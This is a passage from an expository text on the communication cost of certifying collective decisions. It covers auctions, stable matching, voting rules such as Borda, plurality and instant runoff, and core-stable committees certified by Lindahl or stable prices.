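With two bidders this is K − 1 bits, and a fooling set shows why. Suppose both bidders value any bundle with fewer than half the objects at 0 and any bundle with more than half at 1. For each even split, suppose one bidder values their half at 1 and the other values theirs at 0. Every division of the objects, even or uneven, then has a total value of 1.

Suppose one message certifies a division k at two of these profiles, and each bidder's value for k is the same in both. The profiles must differ over some other even split, which the first bidder values in one profile and the second bidder values in the other. Everyone would also accept the message in a combined profile where both bidders value their halves of that split. There the split is worth 2 and k is worth 1, so the message cannot guarantee a loss smaller than 1.

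At most two of the profiles can therefore share a message, one for each bidder who might value k. Twenty objects can be split evenly in C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways, so the certificate needs at least 184,755 bits. Nisan and Segal constructed similar collections of divisions for larger numbers of bidders. In general, improving on the guarantee from giving everything to one bidder requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of objects.

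### Objects without money

Without money, giving one person all the objects is efficient and needs almost no proof. The problem becomes hard again if the allocation must leave nobody worse off than under a status quo, even if people care only about their own objects and always want more.

Segal considers two people who each start with half of L objects and always prefer more objects to fewer. Any division that leaves neither of them worse off must be an even split, and they may rank the even splits in any order. This is the problem of efficiency with a guaranteed status quo, where the alternatives are the C = (L choose L/2) even splits. The earlier formula gives C − 2 + log₂(C + 1) bits, which is at least C − 1. This is about 258 bits for ten objects and about 184,772 for twenty.

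Here too, finding a decision takes hardly more communication than certifying one. The first person can say, for each even split other than the status quo, whether they like it at least as much as the status quo. The second person then picks their favourite from the status quo and the splits the first person accepted. Any split the first person strictly prefers to the result was among the second person's options, so no split is strictly better for both. With 20 objects, this takes 184,773 bits.

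The objects could also be the terms of a contract. Segal describes two parties bargaining over L yes-or-no terms, where one prefers "yes" and the other "no" on each term, other things being equal. If their preferences over contracts are otherwise unrestricted, the number of bits needed to find a contract that is efficient and acceptable to both grows exponentially with L.

### Stable matching

Suppose F firms want to hire from W workers. A firm may hire several workers, a worker can join at most one firm, and everyone cares only about who they work with. A matching is stable if no worker would rather be unemployed and no firm can make itself and all its new recruits strictly better off by hiring them, possibly while dismissing some current staff. Each firm ranks all 2^W groups of workers because one worker may be useful only alongside another.

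A certificate of stability still only needs to mention pairs. For each firm and worker who do not work together, the announcer assigns the pair to one side's budget set. If it goes to the worker, the worker confirms that they do not prefer that firm to their current position. If it goes to the firm, the worker may want to move, so the firm must confirm that it doesn't want them. The firm's budget set contains every group it could form from its current staff and the workers assigned to it. The list of individual workers determines these groups, so the announcer does not need to list the groups separately.

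For example, suppose firm A has one vacancy and firm B has two. Workers 1 and 2 prefer A, and worker 3 prefers B. A ranks the workers 2, 1, 3, and B ranks them 1, 3, 2. Both firms want to fill all their vacancies, and every worker prefers either job to unemployment. The matching in which A hires worker 2 and B hires workers 1 and 3 is stable.

| Pair that does not work together | Whose budget set | What they confirm |
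|---|---|---|
| A and worker 1 | A | A does not prefer worker 1 to worker 2 |
| A and worker 3 | Worker 3 | Worker 3 does not prefer A to B |
| B and worker 2 | Worker 2 | Worker 2 does not prefer B to A |

Assigning the pairs takes at most FW bits, and naming the matching takes another W log₂(F + 1) bits. With F = 10 firms and W = 20 workers, the certificate takes about 270 bits. One firm's complete ranking of the 1,048,576 possible groups of workers would take about 19.5 million bits.

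The certificate cannot be much shorter than this in the worst case, even if no firm wants more than one worker. To prove this, Segal adds a new firm and a new worker to a stable matching and pairs them with each other. The newcomers rank each other last among possible partners, and everyone else ranks the newcomer on the other side just below their existing partner. He shows that if there were a second stable matching, there would be one in which somebody is worse off than with their original partner and the newcomers are still paired. That person and a newcomer would then prefer each other to their partners, so the matching would not be stable. The original matching with the newcomers added is therefore the only stable one. As a result, nearly all of the certificates are needed, and their length approaches FW bits as the market grows.

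The exponential saving comes entirely from not having to describe preferences over groups. If 1,000 firms each hire at most one worker from a pool of 1,000, everyone's rankings take about 17 million bits to describe, and the certificate takes about a million. In a 2005 draft of his paper, Segal therefore listed one-to-one matching among the problems that need about as much communication as full disclosure of preferences.

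### Finding a stable matching

A short certificate may be hard to find, as in Segal's example of the two managers. Naming a suitable pair among 300,000 workers takes only about 37 bits, but finding one takes communication proportional to the number of workers. Each manager can easily check whether a given pair meets their own condition, but the search is hard because each has many acceptable pairs and does not know which of them the other would accept.

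Stable matching avoids a gap this large if the firms treat workers as substitutes, meaning that a worker whom a firm would choose from a large pool is one it would also choose from a smaller pool. A stable matching then always exists, and the deferred acceptance procedure of David Gale and Lloyd Shapley finds one. In the version where workers apply, it runs as follows:

1. Each worker without a provisional place applies to their favourite firm among those that have not yet rejected them.
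2. Each firm provisionally keeps the group it likes best from its applicants and current provisional staff, and rejects the rest.
3. The process repeats until no rejected worker has an acceptable firm left to try, and the provisional places become final.

In the example, workers 1 and 2 both apply to A, which keeps worker 2. Worker 1 then applies to B, which has room for both workers 1 and 3. Because of substitutability, a firm that has rejected a worker never wants that worker back when more applicants arrive.

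The record of applications also supplies the certificate. A pair goes into the firm's budget set if the firm rejected the worker, and into the worker's budget set if the worker never applied to the firm. Segal gives an upper bound of 3FW steps for the procedure. Each step names a pair, so the procedure takes at most 3FW log₂(FW) bits. With 10 firms and 20 workers, that is about 4,600 bits, which is 17 times the length of the certificate but still a tiny fraction of the bits needed to report one firm's full ranking. Segal mentions a similar case with divisible goods, where adjusting prices step by step quickly leads to an equilibrium if raising one good's price increases demand for the others.

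Later work showed that little room remains for a faster procedure in the one-to-one case. In 1976 the computer scientist Donald Knuth asked whether a stable marriage between n women and n men could be found in fewer than about n² steps. In *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication*, Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014) proved that any procedure must communicate on the order of n² bits in the worst case. Segal had already proved a bound of this order for deterministic procedures. The 2014 bound also covers randomized procedures, and it holds even if communication among the women and among the men is not counted.

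The proof relies on a standard problem in which two people each hold a set of items and must determine whether the sets overlap. This takes communication proportional to the number of possible items, even if the two people can make random choices. Checking stability has the same form, with the n² possible couples as the items. One set contains every couple in which the woman prefers the man to her proposed husband, and the other contains every couple in which the man prefers the woman to his proposed wife. The proposed marriages are stable exactly when no couple is in both sets.

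Approximation does not help here either. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved bounds of the same order for finding an arrangement that shares most of its couples with a stable one, and for telling a stable arrangement from one that is far from stable. These are worst-case results, but with random preferences the Gale–Shapley procedure takes only about n log n steps on average. In the worst case it uses on the order of n² log n bits, and they left open whether any procedure can do better.

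### When one side's rankings are public

Certificates can be much shorter if everyone knows how one side ranks the other. Many school districts rank applicants by published criteria, such as distance from the school or having a sibling there, so only the applicants' preferences are private. Gonczarowski and Thomas (2022), in *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, point out that publishing the matching is then enough to certify that it is stable. Each applicant checks whether any school they prefer to their own assignment has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. For 1,000 applicants and 20 schools, the matching takes about 4,400 bits, compared with 20,000 just to assign every pair to a budget set.

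An even shorter announcement gives each school's cutoff, the lowest-priority applicant it admitted. Applicants can work out their own places from about 200 bits by choosing their favourite school among those whose cutoff they meet. But cutoffs alone do not prove that the matching is stable. If the announced cutoffs are so high that nobody gets in, each applicant sees only that they did not qualify. This limitation is consistent with Segal's theorem, because he assumes that everyone knows the complete matching.

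Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that a certificate needs a number of bits at least proportional to the number of applicants, even with only three schools. This is because an applicant's place can depend on how many people with higher priority wanted the same school. Suppose that half of these people wanted it, and that one message could certify this number for two different halves. If one person who belongs to only one of the halves changed their mind about the school, everyone would still accept the message, but the number would be wrong. The certificate therefore has to identify who wanted the school, which takes roughly one bit for each person with higher priority.

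A proof of stability also does not show that the organiser used deferred acceptance, because several matchings may be stable. Suppose schools X and Y have one place each. Applicant 1 prefers X and applicant 2 prefers Y, but X gives priority to applicant 2 and Y to applicant 1. Sending each applicant to the school they like less is stable, because neither has the priority to claim the other's place. But if the applicants propose, deferred acceptance gives both their first choice. In general, it gives every applicant the best place they could get in any stable matching.

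To certify this matching, the announcer adds a diagram. For each place, the announcer finds the highest-priority applicant who would prefer it to their own, if any, and draws an arrow from it to the place that applicant now holds. Applicants can check the arrows using their own preferences and the public priorities. If the arrows form a cycle, everyone in it can move to a place they prefer without making the matching unstable. A stable matching has no cycle exactly when it is the outcome of deferred acceptance with applicants proposing. In the example with two schools, arrows run from X to Y and from Y to X, so the matching fails this test. Each place has at most one outgoing arrow, so the certificate still needs only a few bits per applicant, up to a logarithmic factor.

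Gonczarowski and Thomas do not know whether anyone can find this matching with equally little communication. They contrast it with the outcome of top trading cycles, a procedure in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools. That outcome is efficient for the applicants but not always stable. Finding it and certifying it each take about as many bits as there are applicants, again up to a logarithmic factor.

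## Electing a single winner

An ordinary election must produce exactly one winner, and voters may rank the candidates in any order. Under these conditions, budget sets cannot certify the results of most familiar voting rules. Markets and matching schemes have an advantage here because their organisers can often accept any of several outcomes and usually know something about what the participants want.

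### Comparisons between losing candidates

On Ballots 2, three voters rank the candidates a, c, b and two rank them b, c, a, and a wins the Borda count. If the three voters swap b and c, as on Ballots 1, b wins, although each voter still ranks a above the same candidates. The voters would accept the same budget messages for a before and after the swap, so none of these messages certifies a as the winner.

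Plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first-place votes, fails in a similar way. Suppose seven voters rank three candidates, and two of them then change how they rank b and c.

| | Three voters | Two voters | Two voters | First places | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, b, a | a 3, b 2, c 2 | a |
| After | a, b, c | b, c, a | b, c, a | a 3, b 4, c 0 | b |

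The two voters who changed their minds rank a last both times, so a has not fallen below anyone on any ballot. Candidate a loses because supporters of the other two candidates now all support b.

The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) recounts a Roman case that Pliny the Younger described in the year 105. The Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute some prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who favoured harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal to execute them, and its supporters switched to banishment, which easily won. A plurality vote on all three proposals would have chosen acquittal, so the withdrawal changed the outcome even though no senator's opinion of acquittal had fallen.

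Under both Borda and plurality, the winner still wins if some voters move the winner up and leave the other candidates in the same order. Frank (2011), in *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice*, calls this property weak monotonicity. Maskin's condition is stronger because the winner must still win even if voters also reorder the other candidates, as long as none of them overtakes the winner. Borda and plurality results can depend on how voters order the other candidates, but a budget set only compares the winner with other candidates.

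Allowing ties does not solve the problem. Segal notes that budget sets can certify at least one acceptable alternative in every profile exactly when the rule can be narrowed to a Maskin monotonic one that always selects something. Each profile in these examples has only one winner, so the rule cannot be narrowed further.

### The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem

Designing a better voting rule does not help much either, because of a theorem that Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1977. *Impossibility Theorems* (Endriss, 2019) presents it alongside Arrow's theorem as a classical impossibility result about voting. The theorem covers single-valued rules that allow voters any strict ranking and have at least three attainable alternatives, meaning alternatives that win in some profile. If such a rule is Maskin monotonic, it is a dictatorship, so one voter's favourite among the attainable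 alternatives always wins.

A short proof is possible for two voters and three candidates, a, b and c. It starts from two facts:

- A candidate whom both voters rank first must win. The rule selects this candidate in some profile, and they still win if both voters move them to the top.
- A candidate y cannot win if both voters prefer some other candidate x to y. If y did win, y would still win after both voters moved x to the top, because x was already above y. But x would then be first on both ballots and would have to win.

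Let voter 1 rank the candidates a, b, c and let voter 2 rank them b, a, c. Both prefer a to c, so the winner is a or b. Suppose it is a, and voter 2 moves a to last place. Candidate c cannot win, because both voters prefer b to c. Candidate b cannot win either, because if it did, it would still win after voter 2 moved a back to second place, and a wins under those original rankings. So a still wins, even though voter 2 ranks it last. By Maskin monotonicity, a wins whenever voter 1 ranks a first. If b had won at the start, the same reasoning would show that b wins whenever voter 2 ranks b first.

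The argument works for any pair of candidates x and y, so either voter 1 can make x win by ranking x first, or voter 2 can make y win by ranking y first. Suppose voter 1 has this power over a. Then voter 2 cannot have it over b, because a and b would both have to win when voter 1 ranked a first and voter 2 ranked b first. For the same reason, voter 2 cannot have it over c. Since voter 2 lacks it over b, voter 1 must have it over c, and since voter 2 lacks it over c, voter 1 must have it over b. Voter 1 therefore has this power over all three candidates and is a dictator.

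The last step requires at least three candidates. With two, majority rule is Maskin monotonic, and a certificate only has to name a majority of voters who prefer the winner.

Budget sets can certify every decision of a rule only if the rule is Maskin monotonic. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a single-valued rule that is Maskin monotonic is a dictatorship if at least three alternatives are attainable and all strict rankings are possible. Together, these results imply that, under the same conditions, budget sets can certify every decision of a single-valued rule only if it is a dictatorship.

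The inference does not cover set-valued rules, because the proof relies on two candidates being unable to both win, and a rule such as Pareto efficiency can accept both. The proof also does not show what happens when some rankings are impossible, or whether other kinds of certificate might work.

Other certificates do exist for the Borda count. On Ballots 2, let voters 1, 2 and 3 be the ones who rank a first. The following message certifies a:

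- Voters 1 and 2 each rank the candidates a, c, b.
- Voter 3 ranks a first.
- Voters 4 and 5 do not rank c first.

Candidate a then has at least six points. Candidate b has at most five: none from voters 1 and 2, at most one from voter 3, and at most two from each of the others. Candidate c gets at most one point from each voter, so c also has at most five. Every voter would accept this message in 1 × 1 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 of the 7,776 possible profiles, so it reveals less than the complete ballots do. But voters 1 and 2 have to disclose how they rank the two losing candidates, which they would not have to do under any budget set for a.

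### Options on a line

Some decisions involve options with a natural order, such as amounts of money or opening times. Voters' preferences are single-peaked if each voter has one favourite, the peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Equivalently, nobody ranks the middle of any three options last (De Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026, *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*).

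The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies under this restriction. If the options lie in the order a, b, c, nobody can rank b last, but the proof for two voters extends voter 1's power to b using a case where voter 2 ranks b last.

With an odd number of voters, one rule that works is to choose the median peak, the middle one when all the peaks are in order. Suppose five voters must decide how much to spend on a playground, from nothing to 60,000 euros in steps of 10,000. Their favourite amounts are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 60,000, so the median is 30,000.

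| Voter | Favourite amount | Budget set | What acceptance proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 and above | Their favourite is at most 30,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 30,000 and above | Their favourite is at most 30,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | Every amount | Their favourite is 30,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 30,000 and below | Their favourite is at least 30,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 30,000 and below | Their favourite is at least 30,000 |

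Everyone accepts. Voters 1 and 2 think 30,000 is too much, so they do not want to spend more, and voters 4 and 5 do not want to spend less. Acceptance also proves the claim. If voter 1's favourite were above 30,000, it would be in voter 1's budget set, and voter 1 would refuse the message. The outsider therefore knows that two favourites are at most 30,000, two are at least 30,000 and one is exactly 30,000, so the median must be 30,000.

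The same construction works for any odd number of voters, 2k + 1. One voter whose peak is the median gets the whole line. Of the others, k voters with peaks at or below the median get the half-line from the median upwards, and the remaining k get the half-line from the median downwards. The outsider does not learn how far any of these 2k voters' peaks is from the median.

The message also proves that no majority prefers another amount to 30,000. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have confirmed that they do not prefer any larger amount, and voters 3, 4 and 5 that they do not prefer any smaller one. This holds even if some voters' preferences are not single-peaked, although the proof about the median would then fail. If the outsider is certain that preferences are single-peaked, the announcer could give voter 1 just 30,000 and 40,000, because anyone whose favourite is above 30,000 prefers 40,000 to 30,000.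 But if the outsider were wrong, that message would prove nothing about how voter 1 compares 30,000 with 60,000.

There are seven possible amounts, five voters who could receive the whole line, and six ways to divide the other four voters between the half-lines. That makes 210 possible messages, so the certificate takes about 7.7 bits, while reporting all five peaks takes about 14 bits. The savings are larger with more options. With 1,001 voters and 101 options, the certificate takes about 1,011 bits and reporting the peaks takes about 6,665 bits. Complete single-peaked rankings would take 100,100 bits, because each voter has 2¹⁰⁰ possible strict rankings.

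### What certificates cost for common voting rules

If voters may rank m candidates in any order, each complete ranking takes log₂(m!) bits, so the rankings of n voters take on the order of nm log m bits. Conitzer and Sandholm studied how much of this information common voting rules need by counting the bits that voters send in the worst case. As with any procedure, the record of what voters send can serve as a certificate.

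The table gives the order of growth for the eleven rules. For maximin it gives a range, and for instant-runoff voting it uses a later result by de Panafieu and colleagues. The last column shows roughly how many bits per voter are enough to find the winner among 20 candidates. A complete ranking takes about 61 bits per voter.

| Rule | Who wins | Order of growth | Bits per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
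| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | n log m | 4.3 |
| Plurality with runoff | The majority's choice between the two candidates with the most first places | n log m | 5.3 |
| Instant runoff | The last candidate left after those with the fewest first places drop out one by one | n(log m)² | 9.7 |
| Cup | The winner of a knockout tournament of majority votes | nm | 19 |
| Approval | The candidate whom most voters approve | nm | 20 |
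| Condorcet | The candidate who beats every other one head-to-head | nm | 34 |
| Bucklin | The first candidate to appear among a majority's top choices as the number of choices counted increases | nm | 40 |
| Maximin | The candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best | Between nm and nm log m | 61 |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points for the candidates ranked below them | nm log m | 61 |
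| Copeland | The candidate with the best record of head-to-head wins and losses | nm log m | 61 |
| Ranked pairs | The top candidate in a ranking built from head-to-head results, largest margins first | nm log m | 61 |

Brandt and colleagues list maximin among the rules that need nm bits. But Conitzer and Sandholm state that their lower and upper bounds for it do not match, so the table gives a range.

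A certificate for plurality is smaller than the complete ballots by a factor of about m, and one for instant-runoff voting by a factor of about m divided by log m. For the cup, Condorcet and Bucklin rules, the factor is about log m. For Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs, no certificate is smaller by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A complete approval ballot is a yes or no for each of the 20 candidates rather than a ranking, so the 20 bits are no smaller than the complete ballot.

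In the procedure for Bucklin, each voter first reports which candidates are in the top half of their ranking, which takes m bits. If any candidate is in the top half for a majority, voters then report which candidates from their top half are in their top quarter. Otherwise, they divide their bottom half in the same way. Each round takes half as many bits as the one before, so each voter sends at most about 2m bits in total and never has to submit a ranking.

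Under instant-runoff voting, each of the n voters starts by naming their favourite of the m candidates. When a candidate drops out, only that candidate's supporters have to name another choice. If j candidates remain, the one with the fewest first places has at most n/j supporters. Adding up these fractions over all the rounds gives about n log m extra answers of at most log₂ m bits each, for a total on the order of n(log m)² bits. De Panafieu and colleagues think this could work in small elections but consider it unrealistic in large political ones, because voters would have to stay online or reconnect when prompted.

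### Why the lower bounds apply to certificates

Conitzer and Sandholm described this procedure under the name single transferable vote, but could prove only that the rule needs at least n log m bits. De Panafieu and colleagues closed the gap 21 years later with a fooling set. They illustrate the fooling set with an example of six voters and three candidates, in which the candidate latest in the alphabet drops out if there is a tie for the fewest first places.

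| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, b, a | a |
| Voters 4 and 5 swap ballots | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b | b, c, a | c, b, a | a |
| Only voter 4 changes | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, a, b | c, b, a | c |

On the original ballots, each candidate has two first places, so c drops out. One of c's supporters moves to a and the other to b, which leaves a and b tied at three votes each. Candidate b then drops out and a wins. Swapping the ballots of voters 4 and 5 doesn't change the count, so a wins again. But if only voter 4's ballot changes, b has one first place and drops out first. That vote goes to c, who beats a by four votes to two.

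Suppose the same message certified that a wins, both before and after the swap. Voter 4 would accept it with either ballot, and everyone else would accept it with their original ballot. All six would therefore accept it in the last row, where c wins. So the announcer needs a different message for each of the first two rows.

There are 180 ways to distribute these six ballots among the voters, and a wins in all of them. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that any two of these profiles can be combined into one where a loses. The announcer therefore needs at least 180 different messages, or about 7.5 bits, compared with 15.5 for six complete ballots. Similar collections with more voters and candidates give a lower bound of order n(log m)². Adding a small group of voters whose ballots settle the ties extends this bound to any tie-breaking rule.

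Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds hold even with an announcer, so they apply to certificates. De Panafieu and colleagues state their bound only for procedures, but we can safely infer that it also covers certificates, because a fooling set shows that two profiles cannot share a message, regardless of who wrote it.

For Condorcet's rule, the bound means that any certificate needs a number of bits proportional to nm in the worst case, so the budget certificates described earlier could be shortened only by a constant factor. They name a bare majority of voters for each rival, which takes at most n bits per rival, or 19 bits per voter with 20 candidates. Finding the winner among 20 candidates takes about 34 bits per voter with the best procedure that Brandt and colleagues report, which asks all the voters to compare two candidates at a time and needs about 2m comparisons.

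Restricting preferences also reduces the communication needed for instant-runoff voting. If preferences are single-peaked and everyone knows the order of the candidates, a voter whose candidate drops out only has to say whether their next choice lies to the left or the right. This takes one bit instead of up to log₂ m, and the total falls to the order of n log m. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

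Accepting a candidate whose Borda score is close to the highest saves less. For a fixed margin of error, Brandt and colleagues report an upper bound proportional to nm, so the saving over complete ballots is a factor of about log m. For Bucklin, accepting an approximate winner saves at most a constant factor.

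## Choosing committees and public projects

When a group fills several seats or funds several projects at once, it can give minorities a share instead of letting the majority decide everything. Participatory budgeting, for example, lets residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, report that communities held more than 30 such votes in 2015. If the city simply funds the projects with the most votes, a bloc with just over half the voters can take the whole budget.

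In an approval-based committee election, each voter marks the candidates they approve, and the group elects a committee of k members. In the standard model, voters prefer whichever committee contains more candidates they approve. Participatory budgeting has the same form, but the candidates are projects, which can have different costs.

Approval ballots take only one bit per candidate, so an election office can easily collect them all. But even with every ballot, the office may find it too hard to compute whether a committee gives every group the representation it is due.

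### What a group can claim

If n voters elect a committee of k members, each voter is entitled to k/n of a seat, and a group S can claim |S| · k/n seats. A committee W is in the core if there is no group S and rival committee T such that |T| ≤ |S| · k/n and every voter in S approves more members of T than of W. *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2022) compares the entitlement to a tax payment. If a committee is in the core, no group of voters could have spent its own taxes in a way that they all prefer.

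*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six voters, five candidates and three seats, so two voters together can claim one seat.

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 and 3 | b, d |
| 4 and 5 | b, e |
| 6 | d, e |

The committee {a, c, e} is not in the core, because voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 can claim two seats and all prefer {b, e}. The committee {b, d, e} is in the core, because voters 2 to 6 already have everyone they approve, and voter 1 alone can claim only half a seat. The committee {a, b, c} is also in the core, although it includes no one voter 6 approves. Five voters prefer {b, d, e} to it, but claiming three seats takes all six voters.

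Budget sets can certify any core committee because the core is a rule that groups can block, but the sets have to cover every rival. The example has 25 possible rivals. With 50 candidates and ten seats there are about 13 billion, so this certificate would be far longer than the ballots.

Naming a group of voters and the rival committee they prefer is enough to prove that a committee is outside the core, but proving that a committee is in the core is harder. Munagala and colleagues show that deciding whether a committee is in the core is NP-hard even if nobody approves more than six candidates and no candidate has more than two supporters. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some core committees therefore have no proof that is both short and quick to check. The practical certificates below work for only some core committees.

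### Personal prices for shared projects

In a Lindahl equilibrium, voters have equal hypothetical budgets and face hypothetical personal prices for the projects. Prices differ between voters because everyone shares the same projects, whereas buyers of private goods face the same prices and buy different amounts. At the equilibrium prices, all voters have the same favourite among the combinations of projects they can afford, and a hypothetical producer could not collect more money by spending the budget differently.

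*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) gives an example with two voters, a total budget of 2 and three projects that cost 1 each. Suppose both voters want a park, the first also wants an ice rink, and the second also wants a stage. Each voter has one unit of money. In one equilibrium, each spends half of it on the park and half on the project only they want, which funds the whole park, half the rink and half the stage.

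The economist Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that an outcome supported by such prices is in the core. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Let n voters have one unit each, let B be the public budget, and let x* be the equilibrium outcome.

1. Everyone spends their whole unit on x*, so x* collects n units and costs B. That is n/B for each unit of cost.
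2. No other outcome x collects more per unit of cost, or the producer would have chosen it. The voters' prices for x therefore add up to at most n/B times the cost of x.
3. Suppose every member of a group S prefers x to x*. None of them can afford x, or they would have chosen it. Each one's price for x is therefore more than 1, and together their prices exceed |S|.
4. So |S| is less than n/B times the cost of x, which means that x costs more than |S| · B/n, the group's share of the budget.

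The proof does not depend on how anyone found the prices, so the prices can serve as a certificate. But they do not determine a single outcome. In the example, the second voter could pay for the whole park and the first for the whole rink, leaving nothing for the stage. This is also an equilibrium, although the first voter gets everything they want and the second gets only half.

Foley also proved that if spending is divisible, a Lindahl equilibrium always exists under mild conditions, but his proof gives no practical way to find one. Fain and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for a broad class of utility functions. Goel and colleagues report that Kroer and Peters have since shown how to compute a core outcome efficiently when voters approve projects and the city can partly fund them.

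### When projects are all-or-nothing

Candidates can't be divided, and public projects usually can't either, so Foley's existence proof no longer works. It relies on demand changing gradually as prices change, but a voter who can only have a whole project or none may suddenly drop it when its price rises slightly. Voters also stop spending once they have everything they approve, so the first step of the core argument fails.

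Even when equilibrium prices exist, they may support a bad outcome. In *Market-Based Explanations of Collective Decisions*, Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues describe two voters who both approve candidate a and each approve one other candidate. Each voter has one unit of money and each candidate costs 2/3, so together they can afford all three. Suppose each voter is charged just under 2/3 for a and very slightly more, but still below 2/3, for their own second candidate. Neither voter can afford two candidates at these prices, so both buy only a. The producer collects almost twice what a costs and would lose money on the others. Electing a alone is therefore an equilibrium, although both voters would prefer to elect all three. This cannot happen with divisible spending, because a producer who made a profit on a would want to supply more of it.

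Munagala and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting what each candidate can collect. Give every voter one unit, so that a seat costs n/k. A committee W is Lindahl priceable if there is a price for every voter and candidate such that

- each candidate's prices, added up over all voters, come to at most n/k, and
- any set of candidates that a voter likes better than W costs that voter more than 1.

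Every Lindahl priceable committee is in the core. If every member of a group S preferred a rival committee T, T's prices would add up to more than |S|. But those prices add up to at most |T| · n/k, so T would have more than |S| · k/n members, which is more than S is entitled to.

For the committee {b, d, e} in the six-voter example, a seat costs 2, and the following prices work.

| Voter | Price of b | Price of d | Price of e | Total |
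|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Voter 1 also faces a price of 2 for each of a and c, and everyone else's price for them is zero. Only voter 1 could do better than {b, d, e}, but they would need two of a, b and c, which cost at least 3. In general, if a voter approves u members of the committee, the checker adds up that voter's u + 1 lowest prices among the candidates they approve, and the total must be more than 1.

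No such prices exist for {a, b, c}. Voters 2 and 3 would each have to pay more than 1 for b and d together, and voters 4 and 5 would each have to pay more than 1 for b and e together. Voter 6 would have to pay more than 1 for d alone and more than 1 for e alone. These six amounts total more than 6, but b, d and e can collect at most 2 each, or 6 in total. Berker and colleagues found this example by computer. They also disproved a 2024 conjecture by Munagala and Shen that every core committee is Lindahl priceable. The smallest counterexample has four candidates and two seats.

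### What an audit can establish

A computer can find Lindahl prices, or show that none exist, by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Munagala and colleagues also use the program to measure how far a committee is from passing, by finding the size of each voter's entitlement at which the prices stop existing. The committee {a, b, c} fails by the narrowest possible margin, because prices don't exist at the full entitlement but do if every voter's entitlement is even slightly smaller. But entitlements would have to be 20 percent larger before any group could claim a rival committee it prefers.

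A committee that passes the price audit is certainly in the core, but one that fails may be in the core too. Munagala and colleagues prove that the true margin is at most a logarithmic factor better than the margin the audit computes, but the gap can be large. In one election with 2,046 voters, from a family they construct, halving entitlements is enough to remove every objection to the committee, but the audit passes it only if entitlements fall below a tenth of their proper size. An exact audit would be much harder, because even estimating the true margin to within a factor of about 1.37 is NP-hard.

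### Payments as an explanation

Peters and colleagues wanted payments that could explain to voters why a committee is fair. In their scheme, each voter has one unit of imaginary money and may spend it only on elected candidates they approve. Every elected candidate collects the same amount, p, which the announcer may choose. A committee is stable priceable if payments exist that also pass the following test for every losing candidate c:

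Σ max(money voter i has left, voter i's largest payment to an elected candidate) ≤ p, summed over all voters i who approve c.

The sum is what c's supporters could raise if each used their savings or withdrew one payment. The payments in the table pass with p = 2, because voter 1 is the only supporter of a and c and could offer just 1. The test covers one losing candidate at a time, but Peters and colleagues prove that passing it also rules out groups who want to replace several members at once. A committee that has such payments is therefore in the core, and checking whether it has them takes polynomial time.

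By contrast, {a, b, c} has no such payments. Voter 1 is the only supporter of both a and c, so a candidate can cost at most half a unit, while voter 6 has a whole unit left and would spend it on d. (Goel and colleagues remark in passing that core committees are priceable in a weaker sense, which this example contradicts, because even the weaker version does not let voter 6 keep that much.)

Stable payments also exclude some committees that the core allows but few people would call fair. In one version of an example from Peters and colleagues, 100 voters elect ten candidates. Ten voters approve the same ten candidates. Another 81 voters form nine groups of nine, each approving one candidate of its own, and the last nine voters each approve a different candidate. Giving all ten seats to the first group's candidates leaves the other 90 voters with nobody they approve, but it is in the core because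 a group needs ten voters to claim a seat and each of the other groups has only nine.

This committee is even Lindahl priceable. Each member of a group of nine can face a price of 10/9 for their candidate, which they cannot afford, and the nine prices add up to 10, the cost of a seat. But the committee is not stable priceable. The first ten voters have ten units to pay for ten candidates, so p is at most 1, while each group of nine has nine units unspent. A committee with one of the first group's candidates and the candidate of each group of nine serves 91 voters and is stable priceable with p = 9.

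Some elections have no stable payments. In experiments on real and synthetic ballots, Peters and colleagues almost always found a committee that came close to having them, typically by allowing its size to differ slightly from k.

### One weight for each candidate

Prices for 100,000 voters and 100 candidates make a table of ten million numbers. Goel and colleagues propose a certificate with only one number per candidate, a weight w that is above 0 and at most 1. Candidates who are not elected must have a weight of 1. For each voter v, let φᵥ be the total weight of the elected candidates they approve. The certificate is valid if, for every candidate c,

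Σ w꜀ / (φᵥ + 1) < n/k, summed over all voters v who approve c.

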